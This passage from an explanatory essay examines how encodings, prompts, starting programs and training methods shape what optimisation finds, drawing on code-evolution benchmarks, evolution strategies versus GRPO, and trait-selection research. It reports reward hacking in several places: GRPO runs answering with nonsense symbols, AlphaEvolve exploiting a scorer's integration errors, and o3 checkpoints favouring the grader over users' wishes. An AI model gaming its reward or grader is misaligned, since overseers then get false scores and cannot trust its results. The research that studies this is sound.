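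| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and tied on two. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and tied on two. The baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many programs in parallel.

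Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. In a separate test on circle packing with the minimal prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in one run out of three, so some results in the table may be due to chance. ShinkaEvolve also sent some requests to cheaper models, by design, while the baselines always used the strongest of the three. However, Gideoni and colleagues adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour because it could not compete with the baselines on the default ones.

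The objective still matters despite the baselines' success. Each program could run for five minutes and use that time to optimise its own answer, so much of the search can take place inside a single program. Removing fitness-based selection between programs does not affect that search. The final choice of the best result also depends on the score.

Gideoni and colleagues found the same pattern outside mathematics. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a code-evolution system built for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten competitions. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten tasks that required heuristics for hard optimisation problems. They also tested automated methods for designing sequences of model calls to answer competition mathematics questions. Every method picked designs that had scored well partly by luck, and a majority vote over repeated answers did better than those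 designs on new questions.

### A wider class of functions

All the methods found the same upper bound for the uncertainty inequality. The problem concerns a function f and its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Both must be symmetrical around zero, and neither may be positive at zero. Let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. The product of A(f) and the same distance for the transform is never less than a constant C. The product for any valid function is therefore an upper bound on C, and the methods search for the function with the smallest product.

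AlphaEvolve and the three methods searched among functions of the form

f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) × e^(−πx²)

where each H is a Hermite polynomial, one of a standard family, evaluated at √(2π)·x. A function of this form equals its own Fourier transform, so the product is simply A(f)². The search also requires f(0) = 0, which determines one coefficient from the other three. Multiplying all the coefficients by the same positive number does not move the point where f last changes sign. Only two numbers really matter, so it is not surprising that every method found the same best value.

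Mathematicians had reached a bound of 0.3523 with these functions, and code evolution lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials, up to H₂₈, and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors from large coefficients (the leading coefficient of H₂₈ is 2²⁸, or about 268 million). The rescaling makes the larger set usable without changing which functions the formula can express. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as search in the old one had.

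The result was not a record. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve choose the curve's double roots, the points where it touches zero without crossing, instead of the coefficients.

| Functions allowed | Upper bound on C |
|---|---|
| Four Hermite polynomials | 0.3521 |
| Eight Hermite polynomials | 0.3482 |
| Six chosen double roots | 0.3283 |
| Twelve chosen double roots | 0.3216 |

Mathematicians had previously obtained 0.3283 with double roots, and unpublished work by Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves gives 0.3102. Georgiev and colleagues note that the best function may not be analytic, in which case finding it might require a different formulation.

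### Whether the objective stayed the same

Gideoni and colleagues had to change the scoring program to change the class of functions, but they changed only the encoding, not the objective. The scoring program turns a list of numbers into a function and then measures where that function last changes sign. In the notation f(g(x)) used earlier for a decoded and scored genotype, the first step is the encoding g and the second is the objective f. Every function in the old class is also in the new one, where its last four coefficients are zero, and it receives the same score in both.

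Other changes of formulation fail this test. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres and scored each arrangement by how much its spheres overlapped, with zero meaning a valid solution. Scoring by the number of spheres in a valid arrangement would address the same mathematical problem but give the same arrangements different scores. On a related problem about touching cylinders, they found that the search worked better when the objective was a score based on distances rather than a count of the cylinders that touched.

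A wider class can also expose flaws in the scorer. On one of the autocorrelation problems, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function. It always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited errors in the scorer's numerical integration to get impossibly high scores. They would now restrict the search to bounded step functions with fixed-width steps, which had worked well on similar problems. The restriction would supply a requirement that the scorer did not enforce.

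In program repair, a larger search space often led to fewer correct results because wrong patches passed the incomplete tests. In the uncertainty problem, the scorer measured the quantity of interest, so extra functions could improve the result without causing wrong answers to be accepted.

### Narrower spaces and the ceiling

Gideoni and colleagues also shrank the search space by limiting each of the 26 circles to a radius of at most 0.1. All three methods then reached a sum of radii of 2.514, compared with about 2.64 without the limit. Good unrestricted packings contain circles with a radius of about 0.13, which the limit rules out. No method could have reached 2.64 under the limit, because 26 circles of radius 0.1 add up to only 2.6.

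With the search space restricted, the three methods reached nearly the same scores. On the second autocorrelation inequality, where candidates are step functions, they ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8955 with any number of steps allowed, but scored 0.867 or 0.868 with only ten. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, all three scored 0.3824 with ten steps. This agreement is more informative than the loss in score, since any restriction that removes the best solutions must worsen the best possible score.

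Gideoni and colleagues infer that, with enough money, all methods can probably reach the same best result, so only a larger search space can improve it. The evidence supports this for spaces small enough to search thoroughly, but it is weaker for large ones, where the methods' results still differed at a budget of $20.

Later work on the second autocorrelation inequality shows that a search can stop far below the best score available in its search space. AlphaEvolve's first result was 0.8962. Boyer and Li then reached 0.9016 with a gradient-based method. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, and it also came to use gradient-based methods. Combined with further heuristics, these led to a step function with 50,000 steps and a score of 0.961. The formulation that Gideoni and colleagues used sets no limit on the number of steps, so their search space already contained this function,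 but none of their methods came close to it.

### Prompts and starting programs

A prompt can also steer a search without changing the objective or excluding any program. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known total, suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and recommends particular optimisation routines. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in all three runs with this expert prompt and in one of three with the minimal prompt. With only six runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the prompts were equally good and four of the six runs succeeded, all three runs with the expert prompt would be among the successes one time in five.

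The same expert prompt made both baselines worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the advice targets mistakes ShinkaEvolve tended to make, so it may not help a method that makes different ones. In an earlier version of their work, independent sampling did reach ShinkaEvolve's best result when the prompt included an exact routine for computing the largest possible radii.

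A hint can change what a search finds even if it describes no method. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets in a finite plane of q² points. For every point in the plane, such a set must contain all the other points of some line through that point. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. When the researchers added only the hint that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, AlphaEvolve soon found constructions that did so. For q = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million and q log q is about 94,000.

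On another problem, finding small difference bases, AlphaEvolve needed code to start from. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and the aim is to make the square of the set's size, divided by n, as small as possible. AlphaEvolve could not beat the known value of 2.6571 by itself, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers gave it code for Singer difference sets, a classical construction.

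Advice also shapes the kind of solution AlphaEvolve produces. For the Kakeya needle problem, Georgiev and colleagues asked it for short, readable programs that would work for any number of triangles. The first programs did worse than Keich's well-known construction. After a hint that mentioned this construction, the new programs manipulated binary digits in a similar way. In the researchers' experience, AlphaEvolve makes the most of advice while keeping to its gist, and experts in a problem always got much better results than other users.

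In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each part of a prompt influenced the code that a model wrote. Example code and its accompanying instructions had the most influence. The researchers then gave models established optimisation algorithms as examples and used about the simplest evolutionary search possible, which makes one new program at a time and keeps the better of parent and offspring. They tested this method with three models on two sets of benchmark problems. In five of the six combinations, it had the best average rank, ahead of six other methods, some of which used much more elaborate searches.

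A good starting program can leave little for evolution to do. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, Sander (2026) used a language model to write 13 new versions of a solver, for $27.72, and beat ten records for packing between 101 and 114 circles. But the starting solver had beaten all ten before the first rewrite. The rewrites raised the total score over 12 problems from 59.39 to 59.98, so at least three quarters of the improvement on the ten records came from the starting solver. The old records were also weak. The one for 102 circles was lower than the one for 101, although adding a tiny circle to the 101-circle packing would have given a higher score.

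Literature searches are another way to put knowledge into the prompt. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a system that looks up relevant research before it proposes a program. Its best circle-packing score was 2.981 with the search and 2.735 without it. On a molecular prediction task, the corresponding scores were 0.815 and 0.797.

### When the search method matters

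The kissing number is the hardest result in the table to explain by the search space alone. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record, while the baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. Gideoni and colleagues observe that language models often write out the arrangement directly and, at least in their first answers, do not extend known constructions. They expected repeated improvement to help, but sequential sampling did no better than independent sampling. AlphaEvolve's larger budget, its expert advice and the overlap score could each account for part of the difference, but no experiment has separated their effects.

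Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) compare systems at larger budgets in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. The systems write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The most elaborate one keeps a shared archive of partial proofs and can call AlphaProof, a specialised theorem prover. A proof either passes the check or fails, so the score cannot show which partial proof is closer to success. The system therefore has a cheaper language model rank partial proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and uses the rankings to choose which ones to build on.

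This system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried a basic version, in which independent copies of the model write a proof, read the checker's errors and try again. It also solved all nine. The elaborate system was two to five times cheaper on two of the problems but cost about twice as much on most of the others. The comparison favours the elaborate system because it includes only problems which that system had already solved, so any problem that only the basic version could solve would be missing.

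Changing the language model had a larger effect than removing the archive. When Tsoukalas and colleagues put smaller models into the basic version, it solved none of the nine problems. The objective and the loop stayed the same, so the failure came from the change in mutation operator.

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tested whether a model benefits from following the steps of the scientific method in a loop. The task was to write an algorithm that finds recurring patterns in DNA. In a preregistered experiment, Smith compared ten versions of the loop with repeated independent requests to the same model. Seven versions did no better than the independent requests, and the full version did worse while using seven to eight times as much text. The best version gave the model only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt. Smith concludes that the results came from what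 the model had learned in training and from selection among its outputs.

In other experiments, the search method clearly helped. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares a full evolutionary system with a simpler one and with repeated use of the initial prompt. Only the full system beat AlphaEvolve at packing 32 circles. With 26 circles, the simpler system needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full system to reach the same result. These runs used a 30-billion-parameter open model, and the search method may matter more with a weaker model.

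In *SEAEVO* (2026), Luo, Huang and colleagues added a search over strategies to existing systems, including ShinkaEvolve, without changing the rules for choosing parents and scoring programs. The model identifies a program's weaknesses and describes a new approach in words before writing code. The system groups archived programs by approach and periodically reports stalled approaches to the model. This improved results on four computer systems tasks by an average of 20.6%.

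*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) let a model run its own experiments on a program before submitting it for scoring. The official test cases were hidden, so the model had to create its own from the task description. The paper compared this system with an otherwise identical one that could not run experiments, and both submitted 90 programs per run to the same scorer. On two tasks, packing items into bins and scheduling jobs on machines, the system with experiments produced better programs on average with all three models tested. It also did better on new test cases.

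The strategy search and the experiments both improve how the model produces candidates, without changing the objective or the set of possible programs. Gideoni and colleagues' baselines instead mainly tested whether choosing parents by fitness helps once a strong model is writing the programs. For competition code, they too had to add a step in which the model repeatedly corrects its program until it runs, because first attempts almost always failed.

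## The same reward under different methods of training language models

In code evolution, a language model rewrites programs while its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, stay fixed. Developers also optimise the weights by fine-tuning a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a large body of text. They give it tasks, score its answers with a reward function and adjust the weights to raise the score. The reward is the written objective, and developers can use the same reward with different training methods or pretrained models.

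### Noise in the outputs or in the weights

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token a probability and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning uses this randomness as its source of variation. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average. The program then calculates how each weight affects the probability of each answer, and shifts the weights to make above-average answers more likely.

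Evolution strategies, which descend from the German branch of evolutionary computation, vary the weights instead. If θ stands for all the weights of the current model, one round goes as follows:

1. Make N copies of the model and add random noise σ × ε_n to the weights of copy n. Each entry of ε_n comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the noise.
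2. Score each copy on the tasks. Rescale the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and call the results R_n.
3. Update the weights, with a learning rate α that sets the size of the step:

new θ = θ + α × (R₁ε₁ + R₂ε₂ + … + R_Nε_N)/N

Suppose there are two copies, and the noise for one weight is 1.2 in the better copy and −0.4 in the worse one. The rescaled scores are 1 and −1, so the weight rises by α × (1.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8α. The program uses only the scores and the noise, without calculating how a weight affects an answer.

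On average, this update raises the mean score of slightly altered models around θ, which can differ from the score of θ itself. Evolution strategies therefore favor models that still score well after small changes to their weights, as in the survival of the flattest. This preference is not part of the written reward, and its strength depends on σ.

### Number puzzles and short answers

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models with up to eight billion weights by both methods. Its evolution strategy used only 30 copies per round, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more for far smaller networks. The copies always chose the most probable token, so differences in score came only from the weights.

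One task was Countdown, in which the model must write an equation that combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 44 from 28, 3, 4 and 52 with 28 + 52/4 + 3. Most of the reward was for a correct equation, and a small part was for the right format. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for evolution strategies on every model, with σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. For each reinforcement learning run, they searched a small grid of settings and kept the best. All methods evaluated the same total number of answers. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles each method solved, including two implementations of GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO.

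| Model | Before training | GRPO, first version | GRPO, second version | Dr. GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
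| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 38.8 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

The other experiment was about reward hacking, which means scoring well in unintended ways. Qiu and colleagues rewarded the 7-billion-weight Qwen model for concise answers, whether or not they were right. They trained it on just two questions, one of them "3 + 5", and tested it on eight others. Some GRPO runs produced models that answered with a few nonsensical symbols. None of the models trained with evolution strategies did this.

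Developers commonly prevent such behaviour by adding a penalty to the objective. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Qiu and colleagues tried β = 0 and ten values from 0.01 to 1, running each setting four times. They used no penalty with evolution strategies. The table covers the settings with an average reward above 0.85 and leaves out individual models that hacked the reward.

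| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

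Evolution strategies kept the model closer to the original at a similar reward, although the objective included no penalty for moving away from it. With GRPO, Qiu and colleagues had to add such a penalty to the objective and find a suitable β.

### Tuning, the penalty or the method

Poor tuning explains part of the gap on Countdown. On the smallest Qwen model, changing the implementation of GRPO raised its score from 0.5% to 13.0%, close to the 14.4% that evolution strategies scored. Tuning explains less on the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, where evolution strategies beat the best reinforcement learning result by almost 17 percentage points. But the lead disappeared when Qiu and colleagues compared their method with mathematics models that other teams had carefully tuned. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, three of these models scored 78.0% to 80.6%, and three checkpoints trained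 with evolution strategies scored 76.6% to 80.6%. This comparison isn't exact either, because one of the other teams' models was trained on different problems.

The hacking result is harder to attribute to tuning, because Qiu and colleagues also varied GRPO's learning rate and still found a worse trade-off between reward and divergence. However, a very small penalty (β = 0.0167) stopped the hacking, and GRPO still reached a reward of 0.911, close to the best result for evolution strategies. The difference in hacking therefore applies only to GRPO with a smaller penalty or none, and most developers would not run it that way on such a crude reward.

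The experiment was also small, with 12 runs of evolution strategies, four at each of three noise levels. If the method hacked the reward in one run out of ten, there would still be a 28% chance of seeing no hacking in 12 runs.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning adds randomness at every token, so it has many chances to find a single symbol that earns a high reward. Evolution strategies raise the average score of many neighbouring models, so a hack that works only at one exact setting of the weights gains little. They say they still lack direct evidence for their broader account, in which noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward. If this account is right, evolution strategies should protect against some hacks more than others. A model that gives the same one-word answer to every question would probably keep doing so after small changes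 to its weights, so averaging over neighbours would not select against it.

### Replies about forgetting

Other groups soon tested evolution strategies on language models. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that evolution strategies came close to GRPO on mathematics and reasoning with a similar amount of compute, but did not report the large lead over GRPO seen on Countdown. The models trained with evolution strategies also lost much of their earlier ability at other tasks. Evolution strategies had changed far more of the weights than GRPO had, and the total change was orders of magnitude larger.

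Changes of this kind follow from the update rule. In each round, the noise moves even a weight that has no effect on the score, by about α/√N. With the settings for Countdown, that is 0.0005/√30, or about 0.00009. These random steps partly cancel, but after 500 rounds the weight has typically moved by about 0.002, twice the size of the noise that the search uses to test its copies. The reward has no influence on where such weights end up. Biologists call the equivalent process in populations genetic drift.

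*Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) answers Abdi and colleagues in similar terms. It describes the loss as a drift in performance that often reverses as training continues, and reports that reinforcement learning can cause it too. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports that large changes to the weights need not alter much of what a model does and did not necessarily cause forgetting. It also found that evolution strategies gave broader coverage than GRPO, meaning that the models could solve a wider range of problems when allowed several attempts.

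These replies concern accuracy, coverage and forgetting. They support the view that the two methods produce different models from the same reward, but the evidence on reward hacking still comes mainly from the two-question experiment.

### Rewards with no information in them

If the starting model contributes much of the result, training might improve the model even when the reward is useless. To test this, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500 (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025).

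| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: rewards were random | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. But the rewards that improved Qwen models often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models. Shao and colleagues pointed to the Qwen model's frequent use of computer code in its reasoning, even though it cannot run the code. It reasoned this way in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, even with spurious rewards.

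On average, a random reward should not push the weights in any particular direction. But GRPO uses clipping, which stops an update from raising or lowering a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, but clipping does stop it from falling below 0.72. Clipping therefore limits random decreases in the probability of common tokens, but not random increases. Shao and colleagues found that the gains from random rewards disappeared without clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that training with clipping and random rewards mainly makes a model's outputs less varied. It adds that lower variety can also lock in a poor solution, so random rewards are no substitute for a real one.

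A later objection is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, but it never did so for problems published after Qwen's release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the network for the mechanism and concludes that spurious rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers. It treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so it partly assumes what it tries to explain.

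The large gains are poor evidence that a model can learn mathematics from a useless reward, because test problems had leaked. On fresh problems, the outcome depended on the content of the reward. Even allowing for the leak, the same random reward had very different effects on different models, and what it brought out in the Qwen model, whether code or memorised answers, came from pretraining.

Controlling pretraining is a cleaner way to study the starting model. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on different mixtures of mathematical texts and then applied reinforcement learning. Each model settled on one dominant style of answer, amplifying a pattern already in its pretraining data. Models of different sizes could settle on different styles even after the same pretraining, so the data alone did not determine the style.

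### Which traits spread

Van der Weij and colleagues seek a general account of such effects in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait can be any recognisable feature of a model's behaviour, including one not specified in the reward. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One of these is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to work out what will score well.

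Price's equation, which separates selection from variation in the growth of programs, also applies to language model training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests it on small language models and in a simulation of repeated GRPO updates. In the simulation, the reward depends on an action's quality and not on a separate trait that the action may display. The researchers varied how strongly the trait correlated with quality and how common it was at the start. Price's equation tracked the trait's spread very closely. A trait that no action displayed at the start could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with quality.

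The way the trait's starting frequency matters depends on the training method. Suppose a model shows a trait with probability p, one adjustable number controls p, and answers with the trait earn Δ more reward on average. In a population where each type reproduces in proportion to its score, the trait grows at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p) × Δ

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, it grows at a rate proportional to

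p²(1 − p)² × Δ

The extra factor arises because two effects slow the growth of a rare trait. The model seldom produces the trait, so training seldom reinforces it, and the same change to the underlying number changes a small probability less than a medium one. If p is 1%, the extra factor makes growth about 100 times slower. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates the same "rich-get-richer" pattern and stresses how much depends on the model's properties before reinforcement learning begins.

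A rough calculation with this rule shows why varied training could favour reward-seeking. Suppose there are n kinds of task, and each has a trick that works only there. A general habit such as reward-seeking works on all of them, so it gets n times as much reinforcement as any one trick. If both start rare and bring the same gain, the habit becomes common first when its starting probability is more than 1/n of the trick's. A habit 1,000 times rarer than the tricks therefore needs more than 1,000 kinds of task. *Physics of RL*, which presents a more detailed toy model, also finds that greater diversity can make up for a lower starting probability, with a boundary that is roughly a straight line on log-log axes.

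Some evidence suggests that reward-seeking grows in real training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. This fits the prediction that reward-seeking can spread, but a comparison within one run cannot show that the diversity of the tasks was the cause.

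### Where the likeness to evolution fails

The pretrained model serves as the first population does in an evolutionary algorithm, because it determines which behaviours are common enough for the reward to act on. It is a far more specific starting point than a set of random bit strings. Pretraining has already optimised it to predict text, so it resembles the encoding that Gaier and colleagues learned from good solutions, which biased a new search towards what had been favoured earlier.

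Rare behaviours are also easy to miss, much as rare forms were in the biomorphs. If a behaviour appears in one answer per million, a run that samples 100,000 answers will probably never reward it. But a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so its encoding seldom rules out an answer completely, whereas Dawkins's program could not produce a starfish at all. Developers can also make a rare behaviour common by training the model on examples of it before reinforcement learning starts.

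The training method is a looser match for a variation operator. Mutation in a genetic algorithm does not depend on the score, but GRPO uses the score to calculate the direction in which to change the weights, so variation and selection happen in one step. Evolution strategies are closer to a genetic algorithm because their noise does not depend on the score, but, like GRPO, they keep no lasting population. The update combines the 30 copies into one model and discards them, so two different solutions cannot survive side by side until the search shows which is better.

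## Whether the written objective settles what is found

The same reward can produce different language models, and the same objective can produce different robots, circuits and programs. How much this counts against the objective depends on whether it is meant to determine which solution is best, which one a search eventually finds, which one a search returns in practice, or how the returned solution behaves on inputs that nobody scored.

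### Four claims and their conditions

| The objective fixes | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The best possible solution | The objective is complete, a single candidate scores highest, and the search space contains it |
| What a search finds eventually | All of the above, plus operators that can reach every candidate, a search that keeps its best find, and unlimited time |
| What a real search returns | The budget is large enough, or the problem easy enough, for every encoding in question to lead to the same result |
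| How the result behaves on new inputs | The objective covers every input, or all the top-scoring candidates behave alike on the inputs it leaves out |

The claim about the best solution is close to a definition, because applying one scoring rule to one set of candidates gives the same winner however the candidates are stored. Binary and Gray code represent the same numbers, for example, so the best number is the same in both. But the claim depends on the set of candidates as well as the rule. When expressions could not use multiplication or division, the best fit to the curve x² + x + 1 was a straight line. The claim also requires a single winner, and infinitely many expressions fit that curve's 21 test points exactly. Completeness matters because an incomplete objective still has a top scorer, but that candidate may not be what the user wanted.

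The claim about what a search finds eventually has a short proof. Suppose that, from any population, the operators have a probability of at least ε of producing the best candidate in the next generation. If the search keeps its best find, the chance that it still lacks the best candidate after n generations is at most

(1 − ε)^n

which shrinks to zero as n grows. The condition on the operators is mild. Radcliffe and Surry (1994), in *Fitness Variance of Formae and Performance Prediction*, call it nearly universal for mutation to keep the whole space accessible from any individual. The encoding then affects only ε, and so only the wait.

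The wait can be extremely long. Thompson's chip had about 10^542 possible settings, and each test took five seconds, so testing without a break since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^17 of them.

A search that never accepts a worse score needs a stronger condition, because it can stay trapped however long it runs. Klemm and colleagues study encodings in which each genotype stands for a set of solutions and takes the score of the best one in the set. They prove that, for any objective, if every genotype has a neighbour that stands for a larger set, up to the whole space, then a path leads from any starting point to the best score without ever getting worse. However, scoring a genotype exactly means finding the best solution in its set, which for the largest set is the original problem, so in practice the scores have to come from a quick approximation.

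In real searches, the written objective comes closest to settling what is found when the problem is small or smooth. For example, three code-evolution methods reached the same bound on the uncertainty inequality when only two numbers could vary. On harder problems, a run's result is subject to chance, and the odds depend on the encoding, operators, starting population and budget as well as the objective.

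The claim about new inputs holds in program synthesis with a checker but not in program repair, where the tests cover only some inputs.

### What *Reward is enough* asserts

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in its environment. A squirrel whose single objective is to minimise hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals about the hiding places. The game-playing program AlphaZero received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and learned openings, tactics and endgames that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

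Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is about which abilities a good reward maximiser will have. They do not claim that the reward determines which of many good solutions appears. They describe the hypothesis as agnostic about the nature of the agent and offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent needs. They write that the speed and extent of learning depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and its inductive biases (its built-in preferences for some solutions over others). They also accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails.

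In their argument, the choice of reward matters fairly little, because many different rewards would require similar abilities in a world as complex as the real one. They suggest that a reward of +1 for each round pebble could lead an agent to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and build a company. If they are right, much of what an agent learns comes from the environment, which in their framework includes the agent's own body. An encoding that limits a robot's body would therefore be part of the problem, not the solver.

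They do conjecture that powerful learning agents in rich environments will develop general intelligence in practice. This claim is about real searches, but it is loose enough that many different agents could satisfy it, and hidden specifications concern the differences between those agents.

### Isolating the effect of an encoding

To test the claim about real searches, an experimenter has to change the encoding and keep everything else the same. This is hard because a new encoding usually requires new operators. For example, an operator that swaps two cities makes sense for a list of cities but not for a set of roads. In the first comparison of soft robots, the algorithms differed as well.

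Radcliffe and Surry defined the operators without reference to any particular encoding. In their scheme, an encoding describes each solution by a set of properties. Crossover builds a child from its parents' properties, as far as these are compatible, and fills any gaps at random. Mutation makes the smallest change that gives another valid solution. Together with rules for selection and replacement, these definitions specify everything in the algorithm except the encoding. Choosing an encoding turns the general definitions into concrete operators.

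They compared four encodings of the travelling salesman's round trip. The table shows how each describes the trip 1–2–3–4–1.

| Encoding | Properties of the trip | Smallest mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | City 1 is first, 2 second, 3 third, 4 fourth | Swap two cities, which typically replaces four roads |
| Directed edges | 1 leads to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 1 | Replace three roads |
| Undirected edges | The trip uses roads 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1 | Reverse part of the trip, which replaces two roads |
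| Corners | City 1 lies between 2 and 4, city 2 between 1 and 3, and so on | Reverse part of the trip, which replaces two roads |

The problems were a 100-city trip and a route for a drill that had to make 442 holes in a circuit board. Every encoding started from the same 20 random populations of 100 trips, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

Radcliffe and Surry also tested a way to predict which encoding would do best. They took groups of trips that shared a given number of properties and measured how much their lengths varied within each group. If trips that share a few properties have similar lengths, those properties carry information about the score, and crossover can pass it on. By this measure, corners should do best and permutations worst, with the two edge encodings in between. The results mostly followed this order, and corners gave the best trips overall. But the measure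 rated the two edge encodings equal, while undirected edges beat directed edges in four of five comparisons. Permutations also did better than predicted once.

The objective and the set of possible trips were the same throughout, so this is direct evidence that the objective does not fix what a finite search returns. The same experiments also support the claim about what a search eventually finds. When Radcliffe and Surry improved every candidate by hill climbing before scoring it, the algorithm found the shortest 100-city trip very quickly. Once a search is strong enough to find the best answer every time, the encoding cannot change that answer. On the drilling problem, though, hill climbing took so long with permutations and directed edges that Radcliffe and Surry left those results out.

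The method measures an encoding together with the operators derived from it. The smallest mutation replaces two roads under one encoding and four under another, so part of the difference in performance may come from step size. This fits Caruana and Schaffer's view that the bias is a property of the combination. An encoding can also make some solutions common in the first random population, but giving every encoding the same starting trips removes this effect. A fuller test would add runs in which each encoding generates its own starting population.

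An experimenter can't detect a hidden specification from trip length alone and has to compare features that the objective does not score, as Clune and colleagues did when they recorded which legs moved together. Repeating the runs with larger budgets would help to show why results differ. A difference that shrinks as the budget grows is a delay, while one that persists suggests that the search is trapped or that the search space lacks the solution.

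### The reply that it is all specification

Someone who thinks the objective settles what is found can accept these results and reply that the encoding and operators are also part of the specification. On this view, the true objective is whatever the whole setup maximises, and the user has written down only part of it. Some alignment researchers use "task specification" in a broad sense that includes the training environment.

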